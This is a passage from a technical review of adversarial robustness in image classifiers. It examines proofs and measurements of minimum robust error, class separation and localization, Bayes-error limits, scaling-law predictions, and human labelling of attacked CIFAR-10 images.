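Yang and colleagues also constructed a robust classifier for any task with separated classes. They call a distribution r-separated if inputs from different classes are always at least 2r apart. For each class i, with X⁽ⁱ⁾ as the set of all its possible inputs, define

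$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,X^{(i)}\big),$$

and choose the class with the smallest value. An unaltered cat has a value of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. Changing an input by at most r changes each value by at most 1. After the attack, the value for "cat" is therefore at most 1 and every other value is at least 1, so "cat" still wins, apart from an exact tie when the attacker uses the whole budget and the separation is exactly 2r. This classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at the same time.

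A neural network can represent a similar classifier. Yang and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with the test images included, and it classified 99.99% of those images correctly under attack at a budget of 0.031. Their network trained without the test images classified less than 50% correctly. The experiment shows that the architecture can fit these particular images robustly, but any sufficiently large network might memorise them.

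### Can a sample show that classes are separated?

The main objection to these limits is that classes can look separated in a finite sample even if they are not separated in the underlying distribution. The distance-based classifier needs the set of all possible cat images, but a dataset contains only a few thousand of them. Cat and dog images outside CIFAR-10 might be much closer together than any in the dataset.

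If CIFAR-10 labels were random, no classifier could average more than 10% accuracy on new images, even without an attacker. Yet the closest training images with different random labels are still 0.125 apart, twice the distance at which conflicts begin (0.062). The same calculation would therefore give a minimum error of zero when the true minimum is 90%.

The example with one strong and 900 weak features has the same problem, even though its labels are not random. Two inputs conflict at a budget of 0.1 only if they differ by no more than 0.2 in all 901 features. A random pair is this close with a probability of less than one in 10⁸⁰⁰. No sample anyone could collect would contain a conflict, so the computed limit would be zero, but the true minimum error is 18.4%.

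The minimum error computed from a sample is, on average, too low. For any fixed classifier, the average error on a random sample equals the true error, but the best classifier for a particular sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole distribution. A clearly positive computed minimum would therefore be evidence of a real limit, while a value of zero is compatible with almost any true minimum.

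In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved two central limit theorems about the sampling error, which describe how an estimate varies from one large sample to another. In the first, the minimum adversarial risk computed from n examples varies around its own average by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. That average can differ from the true minimum, so a stable estimate can still be wrong. The second theorem is centred on the true value, but it requires smoothing the problem first. Both theorems assume that the transport problem has a unique optimal solution, which Kim and Kwon proved for two classes, provided that each is spread continuously over a connected region.

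Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect robustness on the whole distribution. They point out that the test images, which were not used to choose anything, are also far from training images of other classes. They argue that even if some images of cats and dogs are very close, such pairs must be rare, so high robust accuracy on the test set should be possible. But CIFAR-10 would also pass this check with random labels, since the closest test and training images with different labels would still be 0.098 apart. The check shows that close pairs are rare in samples of this size, which may be true of almost any two distributions in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

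They also point out that the real labels give larger separations than random ones. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of images with different labels is 0.212 apart with the real labels and 0.125 apart with random ones. But the average distance to the nearest image with a different label barely changes, at 0.479 against 0.476. Most of the separation in CIFAR-10 therefore has little to do with classes. Any two photographs are likely to differ strongly in at least one of their 3,072 colour values, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest of these differences.

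Pydi and Jog accept that the true minimum error may be above zero for strong attacks. To estimate it more closely, they replaced each image with a Gaussian cloud centred on it, so that the classes overlap. For cats and dogs at an ℓ2 budget of 3, this raised the minimum error from 0 to at least 25%. But they set the standard deviation of the noise to half the average distance between images of the two classes. Working backwards from the 25% gives a standard deviation of about 9 in every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would make any photograph unrecognisable, and their formula gives an error of about 16% for these clouds even without an attack. The 25% is therefore a limit for classifying noisy data, not evidence that real images of cats and dogs overlap.

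A better argument for a true minimum near zero at 8/255 rests on the assumption that no change within the budget alters an image's true class. If so, a classifier that follows the ground truth is perfectly robust under the corrupted-instance definition, regardless of the sample. The benchmarks are built on this assumption, and researchers can test it by asking people to classify altered images. The measured separations are consistent with it but add little support.

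The objection is weaker when researchers use the limits to study training. On a fixed set of training images, the minimum error is exact because those images are the whole distribution. If adversarial training leaves a 60% error on images that some classifier could classify with almost no error, the cause is the training or the network.

Even when classes are truly separated, a given amount of data may not be enough to learn a robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there is a family of two-class tasks where this happens. Each task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple algorithm always learns a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy, but every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family. In all these tasks, the sign of one coordinate gives the label. An attacker must be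 able to flip that sign, because otherwise the linear classifier would be robust too.

### The cost in accuracy when classes overlap

Robust networks are less accurate on ordinary images, and some researchers have argued that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues supported the argument with a task much like the one with strong and weak features, in which accuracy depends on many weak features that an attacker can reverse. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in that task overlap, whereas image classes appear to be separated. When classes are separated, the distance-based classifier is both accurate and robust, so robustness does not require a loss of accuracy. This reply depends on the strength of the evidence that image classes are separated.

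If the classes overlap, the best robust classifier may differ from the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest ordinary error. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a bound on how far apart the two can be when there are two classes and the classifier may be any function. Within any bounded part of the input space, the region that the robust classifier assigns to a class is within a distance of order ε of the Bayes classifier's region if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and of order √ε if the boundary has corners. The proof assumes that the class densities vary smoothly enough and cross at a definite rate at the boundary. An earlier bound was of order ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that exponent is so small that the earlier bound allowed a large shift even for a tiny budget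 ε.

Morris and colleagues conclude that flexible classifiers sacrifice little accuracy for robustness. They define accuracy as the distance between the two regions, but a short distance can contain a lot of probability. In the example with 900 weak features, the best robust classifier at a budget of ε = 0.1 uses only the strong feature. A typical input on its boundary is only about ε from the Bayes boundary in the ℓ∞ norm, yet the error without an attack rises from 0.08% to 15.9%. A more flexible classifier would not help, because the Bayes classifier already has the lowest possible error without an attack, and the robust classifier already has the lowest possible error under attack at this budget.

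The theorem also has a version for finite samples, which needs at most about 1/ε³ᵈ examples. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that bound has nearly 14,000 digits. The constants in the distance bounds also typically grow with the number of dimensions, so the theorem describes how the boundary behaves as the budget shrinks but does not give a usable estimate of how much accuracy a classifier loses on photographs by being robust.

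## Classes that occupy small volumes of image space

Image classes may be far apart, and they may also occupy a small volume. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 colour values, and almost every such list looks like static, so pictures of cats fill a tiny fraction of the space. The density theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives only weak guarantees that adversarial examples exist for such classes. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines what the existence of a robust classifier implies about the volume of the classes.

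### Localization and concentration of measure

Pal and colleagues call a class that occupies little volume "concentrated", which is confusing because the impossibility proofs rely on concentration of measure. The same three researchers switched to "localized" in a follow-up, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024). In the 2023 version of the definition, a class with distribution q over n colour values is localized if some set S satisfies

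$$q(S)\ge 1-\delta,\qquad \mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

where δ is small and C is a constant. A single set S is enough, and the definition does not involve distances between images. Concentration of measure, by contrast, is a claim about how quickly every set of noticeable probability grows, so it depends on the distance used.

Researchers use concentration to argue that robust classifiers cannot exist and localization to argue that they can, but a distribution can have both properties. The 2024 paper gives the example of a uniform distribution on a cube with sides of length a. The cube's volume is aⁿ, so the distribution becomes more localized as a shrinks. But if distance is the number of values changed, the distribution's concentration function is the same for every a, because rescaling images does not affect how many of their values differ.

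### What a robust classifier implies

The 2023 theorem assumes that all images lie in a ball of radius 1 and that the attacker can move an image by at most ε in ℓ2 distance. If a classifier's adversarial risk under the corrupted-instance definition is at most δ, then its risk on at least one class is also at most δ. Let A be the region the classifier assigns to that class. An input from the class is safe only if every point within ε of it is also in A. The safe inputs therefore lie in A₋ε, the set left after removing a layer of thickness ε from the boundary of A, so A₋ε contains at least 1 − δ of the class.

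In high dimensions, removing even a thin layer removes almost all of the volume. A ball of radius 1 shrinks to one of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the original volume. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality shows that no other region inside the ball keeps a larger share. For any two compact sets E and F,

$$\mathrm{Vol}(E+F)^{1/n}\ \ge\ \mathrm{Vol}(E)^{1/n}+\mathrm{Vol}(F)^{1/n},$$

where E + F contains every sum of a point in E and a point in F. If E is A₋ε and F is a ball of radius ε, their sum fits inside A. Since A is no larger than the unit ball, it follows that

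$$\mathrm{Vol}(A_{-\varepsilon})\ \le\ (1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)\ \le\ e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

All CIFAR-10 images fit in a ball of radius 27.7 around mid-grey. Relative to that radius, the benchmark ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is ε = 0.018. The safe part of the region labelled "cat" is therefore at most about one part in 10²⁴ of the region's volume. This is a mild restriction, because shrinking a ball's radius by 2% in this many dimensions reduces its volume by more than a factor of 10²⁴.

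The theorem also assumes that no image is within ε of the edge of the unit ball. Every class therefore lies in a ball of radius 1 − ε and is localized at the rate ε, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem only reduces the constant C, from the volume of the whole ball to the volume of A. Pal and colleagues give a version for equally common classes that covers every class, with C equal to the volume of the largest region the classifier assigns to any class. With ten classes, this region fills at least a tenth of the ball, so C shrinks by at most a factor of ten. That version also multiplies δ by the number of classes, so with 1,000 classes it gives no information unless the adversarial risk is below 0.1%.

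### Separation is also necessary

Localization does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists. If cats and dogs occupied the same tiny set, no classifier could reliably tell them apart even without an attack. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Each class k must have a set S_k that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They prove that some classifier then has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ.

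The classifier assigns label k to every point that is within ε of S_k but not within ε of any other class's set, and it can label the remaining points arbitrarily. An input from S_k is still within ε of S_k after an attack. The attack can succeed only if the altered input is also within ε of another class's set, so the original must have been within 2ε of that set, and at most a fraction γ of the class is that close.

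This proof doesn't use the volume of the sets, so the result would hold even for classes that occupy large volumes if they were far enough apart. It essentially uses the distance-based classifier of Yang and colleagues, but allows a few exceptions.

The required separation cannot in general be reduced from 2ε to ε, although Pal and colleagues suspect that a better construction could do this. Two classes that each consist of a single point, 1.5ε apart, would meet the weaker requirement, but their midpoint would lie within ε of both, so no classifier could be robust on both classes.

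The 2024 paper extends the theorem to any measure of distance and builds a classifier for attacks that change only a few pixels. The classifier learns a collection of labeled boxes in image space and gives each image the label of the nearest box. The distance to a box is the number of pixels whose values fall outside the box's ranges, so changing one pixel changes that distance by at most one. At least half of the MNIST test images are provably safe against changes to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. Boxes proved difficult to train on more complicated datasets, although the theorem also applies to those datasets.

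### A localized class on a sphere

Pal and colleagues constructed an example on a sphere of radius 1, with distances measured along its surface. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P, and its density at distance θ from P is proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²θ. The area at distance θ is proportional to sinⁿ⁻²θ, so the two factors cancel and the distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally likely.

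The spherical version of the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues covers any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the sphere. An input from that class is misclassified or vulnerable with probability at least

$$1-V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where V is the highest density of the class relative to a uniform distribution. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so the theorem guarantees nothing for any budget. The infinite peak isn't essential. In 100 dimensions, the cap that holds class 1 covers less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the sphere. Even if class 1 were uniform over the cap, the theorem would guarantee nothing for budgets below 2.1, although two random points on the sphere are typically only 1.57 apart.

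Pal and colleagues use a classifier with a flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P. An attack with a budget of 0.02 succeeds on a fifth of class 1 and almost none of class 2, so the adversarial risk is 10%. At a budget of 0.1, the risk reaches 50%. Moving the boundary farther from P makes the example much more convincing. Nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from P, so the region between the classes is wide and almost empty. If the boundary is at distance 0.8, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot succeed on any input from class 1 and succeeds on only about 0.4% of class 2. The adversarial risk is about 0.2%, even though class 2 is spread over nearly the whole sphere and is not localized.

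### The argument from human vision

Pal and colleagues argue that natural images must be localized because people can classify them robustly. Their theorem supports this only if people are robust in the norm it uses. The paper does not report how often people err under the worst possible change within an ℓ2 budget. This would be difficult to measure because standard attacks follow a network's gradient, and nobody can compute a person's. People's ability to cope with random noise, or with changes designed to mislead a network, does not show that they are robust to the worst case.

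The 2024 paper makes the same argument for changes to a few pixels, but notes that the localization parameters implied by human vision are unknown. If a classifier withstands changes to ε of an image's n values, at least one class lies almost wholly in a volume of at most C exp(−ε²/n), where C is slightly above 1 if the classifier gives that class a small share of the cube. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so robustness to ten changed values puts essentially no limit on the volume. Robustness to changes in 1% of the values would limit it to at most about three ten-millionths of the cube.

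As evidence that image classes are separated, the 2023 paper states that an ℓ2 change of 0.1 is unlikely to turn a dog into a cat. That would put the classes at least 0.1 apart. The theorem requires a separation of 2ε, so this evidence supports robustness only up to a budget of ε = 0.05.

Natural images are probably localized, since random colour values almost never resemble a photograph. But this doesn't depend on human robustness or determine how much robustness is possible.

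### Measuring localization at several resolutions

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how localization and vulnerability change with image resolution by scaling the same pictures from three datasets to different sizes. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

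To measure localization, they drew a box around all the images in a class, with its edges along the principal components, and computed

$$\lambda=-\frac{\ln \mathrm{Vol}(\text{box})}{n}.$$

The box has the same volume as a cube with sides of length e^(−λ), so a higher λ means stronger localization. As the resolution increased from 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for VegSeed, from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB. For VegSeed, the sides of the equivalent cube shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The classes also shrank relative to a box around the whole dataset.

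A box has no volume if there are fewer images than dimensions, and a 96 × 96 image has 27,648 values. The researchers therefore used flips, crops, filters and similar changes to create at least 30,000 images per class, from only 300 originals for VegSeed. With so few images for the number of dimensions, the box is too narrow in many directions, and a new image would probably fall outside it. For independent Gaussian data, this effect alone would raise λ by almost 0.4 between the two resolutions. The measured increases are 1.4 or more, but variants of the same photograph are not independent, so the bias could be larger than 0.4. Uniform random noise would give a negative λ under the same procedure, so the positive values reflect some real structure in the images.

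If the boxes are even roughly right, the density theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is useless for these datasets. At λ = 0.80, it guarantees nothing unless the attacker changes a typical colour value by about half its full range.

### Attacks become easier as resolution rises

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained classifiers on versions of the images from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. They used three convolutional networks (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50) and a classifier built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. They trained each architecture in four ways: without a defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with a denoiser. This gave 192 networks across all datasets and resolutions.

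For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each correctly classified image that would cause an error. They measured the mean squared change per colour value and recorded the level sufficient to cause errors on 90% of these images. The table gives this level for the most robust network at each resolution, along with the corresponding ℓ2 length, √(n × mean squared change).

| Dataset | Measure | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
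|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Mean squared change, millionths | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| VegSeed | ℓ2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | Mean squared change, millionths | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| Food-30 | ℓ2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | Mean squared change, millionths | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 |
| ResynthDB | ℓ2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The mean squared change needed fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and 22 for ResynthDB. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, all 16 combinations of architecture and defence were easier to attack at 400 pixels than at 64. Adversarially trained networks were the most robust in every case except ResynthDB at 400 pixels, where CLIP with JPEG compression was. ResNet-50 was the best architecture at every resolution for Food-30 and above 64 pixels for VegSeed.

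However, the total ℓ2 length of the change needed for an attack rose, so whether attacks became easier depends on the measure. Mean squared change is fairer for comparing resolutions, because enlarging an image increases the ℓ2 length of the same visible change, as with the enlarged MNIST digits of Shafahi and colleagues. From 64 to 400 pixels, the length of the same visible change would grow by a factor of 6.25, but the measured lengths grew by factors of only 1.3 to 2.7.

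The adversarially trained networks may have had a further disadvantage at high resolution. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual, the attack could move an image by at most 2 in total. The mean squared change from a move of that length is 39 times smaller at 400 pixels than at 64 pixels. This cannot explain the whole trend, however, because undefended networks also became more vulnerable.

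### Why would localization and vulnerability rise together?

Stronger localization should make the impossibility theorems less relevant, yet the networks became easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that high-dimensional geometry alone may not explain adversarial examples. They leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, the structure of real images, and the design of neural networks. They did not test whether the classes are separated because they consider this intractable for real images.

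A simple construction suggests that more pixels alone do not lower the limit on robustness for a given accuracy. A classifier for images 256 pixels wide could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and then apply a classifier trained on the resulting 64-pixel-wide images. Averaging never increases the mean squared size of a perturbation, so the combined classifier is at least as robust by this measure as the 64-pixel one. It would also have the same accuracy as the 64-pixel classifier, which was typically lower than at higher resolutions.

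In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues had already argued that the classifiers are at fault, since image distributions become more sharply peaked as resolution rises. Engineers usually start training with random weights whose typical size is 1/√n for a neuron with n inputs. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all n inputs by ε in the most harmful directions, which changes the neuron's output by about n × ε/√n = ε√n. Vulnerability therefore grows with the square root of the number of inputs even before training begins. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for most common architectures and found that the dependence persisted after training, although strong regularization eventually removed it.

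If this effect were the only one, the ℓ2 length needed for an attack would stay constant as resolution rose. For the undefended Food-30 networks, that length grew by factors of 1.2 to 2.4 between 64 and 400 pixels, much closer to constant than to the factor of 6.25 that would keep the mean squared change the same. The CLIP classifier complicates this explanation. It resizes every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, so the number of inputs to the network never changed, yet the mean squared change needed on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5. One possible reason is that an attacker who can alter only 64 × 64 pixels cannot produce the fine patterns to which the network is most sensitive.

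Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to directions in which the training images hardly vary. They compared the number of values in an image with its intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways nearby images differ. For ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches, the number of values rose from 12,288 at 64×64 pixels to 307,200 at 320×320, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. Ordinary training does little to control how a network responds to changes in the many unused directions, so an attacker can exploit them. Networks trained on the larger pictures were easier to attack.

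Haldar and colleagues also added plain grey borders to MNIST digits. The borders contain no information, and a classifier that ignored them would be exactly as robust as before. But ordinarily trained networks became more vulnerable as the borders grew wider.

The borders are a cleaner test than resolution, because raising the resolution can also reveal fine details that distinguish the classes. This matters most for ResynthDB, where the traces left by an image generator may be faint and averaging the pixels could erase them. Some of the added vulnerability at higher resolution may be unavoidable for a classifier that uses those traces.

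## Ambiguous images, Bayes error and human performance

A low-resolution photograph of an animal seen from behind may show a cat or a dog, and no classifier can always be right about such pictures. If p(k | x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k, the best answer is the most probable class, which is wrong with probability 1 − max p(k | x). The Bayes error is the average of this over all inputs:

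$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_k p(k\mid x)\big].$$

An attacker can raise the minimum error above β by pushing inputs with certain labels into the region where the labels are uncertain.

Suppose two equally likely classes are uniform on the intervals [0, 1] and [0.8, 1.8]. Only inputs between 0.8 and 1 are ambiguous. They make up a fifth of the data, and any classifier gets half of them wrong, so the Bayes error is 10%. If an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.1 and the classifier's threshold is 0.9, the attack succeeds on every first-class input above 0.8 and every second-class input below 1. That is a fifth of each class, so the error doubles to 20%. No other classifier does better, because each first-class input between 0.6 and 1 can be shifted to the same point as the second-class input 0.2 to its right. These pairs contain 40% of the data, and any classifier gets at least one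 input in each pair wrong.

### A limit computed from class densities

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, by Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun, applies this idea to image datasets. The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability density of each class.
2. Blur each density by averaging it over all changes within the budget. This can increase the overlap between classes but never reduces the Bayes error.
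3. Take the classifier that picks the most probable class after blurring. Count every input within ε of its decision boundary as an error, along with any input farther away that it gets wrong.

They compared the resulting limits with certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a program can prove that no allowed change causes an error. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy.

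| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Computed limit on robust accuracy | Certified accuracy of their network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 85.72% | 84.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 75.0% | 73.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 60.12% |

Moons is an artificial dataset of points in two crescents, and its densities have a known formula. For the photographs, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each sampled image and adds up the bumps. They argue that the CIFAR-10 limit fits the slow progress of certified training, whose record rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Their CIFAR-10 budget is a quarter of the usual 8/255, and a larger budget would lower the limit further.

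### Classifiers that exceed the limit

The limit depends only on the data, so it should hold for every classifier, certified or not. But the classifier in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) exceeds it, with 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images certified at 2/255. The classifier runs a network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer. The certificates rely on sampling, so each has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

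A margin of 0.7 points is not much larger than the sampling error of the test set. The best current network provides stronger evidence, since it keeps about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its true robust accuracy at 2/255 could be below 67.49% only if AutoAttack, with four times the perturbation budget, missed adversarial examples for more than 7% of the test images.

Certificates that don't rely on sampling are still below the limit. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reached 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255. SortNet, a specialised architecture, reached 40.39% at 8/255. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that better tuning raised older methods above their published CIFAR-10 results at 2/255, and that recent advances were smaller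 than they had seemed.

Much of the remaining shortfall comes from the difficulty of proving robustness. Melis and colleagues trained their certified network to imitate an adversarially trained one that kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255. The verification program couldn't prove the adversarially trained network robust on any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit. Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate, so low certified accuracy is weak evidence of how ambiguous the images are.

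### Why the computed limit is too low

One problem with the method is that blurring averages over all allowed changes, as if the attacker chose one at random, while a real attacker chooses the worst. The third step then computes the error of a single classifier on blurred data, and another classifier might do better on the real data. For example, if the second class in the interval example is moved to [1.2, 2.2], a threshold at 1.1 withstands every attack with a budget of 0.1. But blurring spreads both classes into the gap, and the formula counts the blurred inputs between 1.0 and 1.2 as failures, so it gives a minimum error of 2.5% when the true minimum is zero.

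The other problem is that the density estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps. With narrow bumps, the CIFAR-10 classes don't overlap because the sampled images of different classes are too far apart, so the minimum error is zero. With very wide bumps, the classes merge and the minimum error approaches 90%.

The paper doesn't report the width of the bumps it used. A common default, Scott's rule, multiplies the spread of the data by m^(−1/(n+4)) for m images with n values each. For 5,000 images with 3,072 values each, that factor is 0.997, so each bump would be almost as wide as the whole class. As with Pydi and Jog's Gaussian clouds, the limit would then apply to noisy images instead of real ones.

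The estimates of ordinary Bayes error also look too high. Zhang and Sun calculated them with a separate method and report values between 3.1% and 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of CIFAR-10 test images right, so the Bayes error of those labels is probably no more than about 0.5%.

Even a Bayes error of 5.2% would not make the limit plausible. A classifier that always picks the most probable class fails under attack only on inputs that it already gets wrong or that the attack can change enough to make another class most probable. For its error under attack to reach 32.5%, more than 27% of CIFAR-10 images would have to be within 2/255 of an image with a different most probable class. That is hard to believe, since a change that small is barely visible.

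Zhang and Sun answer the objection that image classes are well separated. They point out that photography and compression lose information, and that people disagreed about the labels of more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Some ambiguity certainly exists, but most of this disagreement is slight and would support a limit of only a few points.

They also tried a stricter definition, under which a classifier must match every label that an input or its neighbours could have. An image that 99 people in 100 call a cat then always counts as a failure. On Moons, where every point has some chance of belonging to either crescent, the measured robust accuracy fell from 84.24% to almost zero. Benchmarks don't use this definition, which would make robustness nearly impossible whenever labels are even slightly uncertain.

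In a follow-up, Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, allowed a classifier to err on a small share κ of the changes within the budget. They proved that if the best such classifier meets this weaker requirement on an input, it also withstands every ℓ∞ change there up to

$$\varepsilon\big(1-(2\kappa)^{1/n}\big).$$

For CIFAR-10 with κ = 10% and ε = 2/255, this guarantee covers only about a thousandth of one colour step. Allowing a few failures therefore makes the requirement much weaker in high dimensions, which raises the limit on accuracy. Zhang and Sun report that the best trained network, at about 91%, came within 0.2 points of this limit. An ordinary classifier with 99.5% accuracy would probably exceed it, because random changes this faint rarely alter a good network's answer. Zhang and Sun acknowledge that the class probabilities needed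 for their limits can be difficult to obtain.

### A predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for a limit by extrapolating from trained networks, without estimating any densities. They adversarially trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a standard convolutional architecture, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss under attack at 8/255. If the synthetic images were as good as real ones, it would be

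$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow, but slowly. Halving both takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images. The last term, 0.48, is the loss that would remain with unlimited scale.

To convert loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line, approximately

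$$\text{accuracy}=1.26-0.75\,L.$$

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues' second formula puts the final loss at 0.52, which corresponds to 87%. With synthetic images of the quality available in 2024, their first formula gives 84%. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time about 3,000 years.

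The fit can't establish their conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible. The constant 0.48 includes all the loss that larger networks and more data don't remove, and some of that may be due to the architecture or the training method. The conversion from loss to accuracy also extrapolates far beyond the data, since none of the networks had gone much above 75% accuracy. The straight line used for the conversion must fail somewhere, because it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss.

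The prediction is still untested. The best score among later models is far below the plateau, and it comes from a vision transformer, which the WideResNet fit doesn't cover.

### Attacked images that no longer show their original class

Bartoldson and colleagues then examined whether the images might explain the plateau. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later classified the originals.

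On average, participants identified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals, and each participant's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If they also identified all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. Nobody checked this assumption, so the figure is an upper estimate. About 6 of the 9.5 percentage points of error came from the attack, and the rest came from mistakes that people also made on the originals.

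The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid: they no longer clearly showed their original class. For 39% of these, or nearly 3% of the whole test set, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had added recognisable features of a bird, deer or dog to some of these images. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

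Removing the invalid (unrecognisable) images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. About three quarters of the network's failures were on valid images.

These results are direct evidence against the benchmark assumption that no change within 8/255 alters an image's true class. That assumption was the best argument for a minimum error near zero on CIFAR-10. The exact share of invalid images is uncertain, because there were few participants, they knew the project, and they saw images only 32 pixels wide. The images also came from attacks on one network, and attacks on another might produce more or fewer invalid ones.

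The agreement between the human estimate and the predicted plateau is weak evidence that they have the same cause. The plateau is a prediction for hypothetical networks under attacks designed against them, while the human estimate comes from attacks designed against an existing network. The predicted plateau also varies by several points depending on the formula and the quality of the training images.

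### Does human vision prove that robust classifiers exist?

A person is a kind of classifier, and people recognise most attacked images. This doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, because the attacks in these tests were designed against a network. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures don't show how people would perform if they were the target. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44% of the images that had fooled the network, but they caution that, for the same reason, this doesn't make GPT-4 more robust.

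Researchers study human robustness by testing whether attacks designed for networks also affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, adapted their networks to match the first stages of human vision and used image changes that fooled many different models. These changes also influenced people's answers when they saw the images only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that subtle changes designed for networks affect human perception.

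The effect is larger when the attacked network is robust. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small image changes designed on adversarially trained networks could strongly and precisely alter the category people saw, while those designed on ordinary networks could not. They describe their results as lower bounds because even these networks are imperfect models of human vision. A better model might reveal smaller changes that work on people.

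*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people can predict how machines will label adversarial images, which suggests that people and machines rely on some of the same features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance with better controls on the images and the answer choices. Both papers study whether people and networks give the same answers, not whether a small change to a photograph can alter a person's answer.

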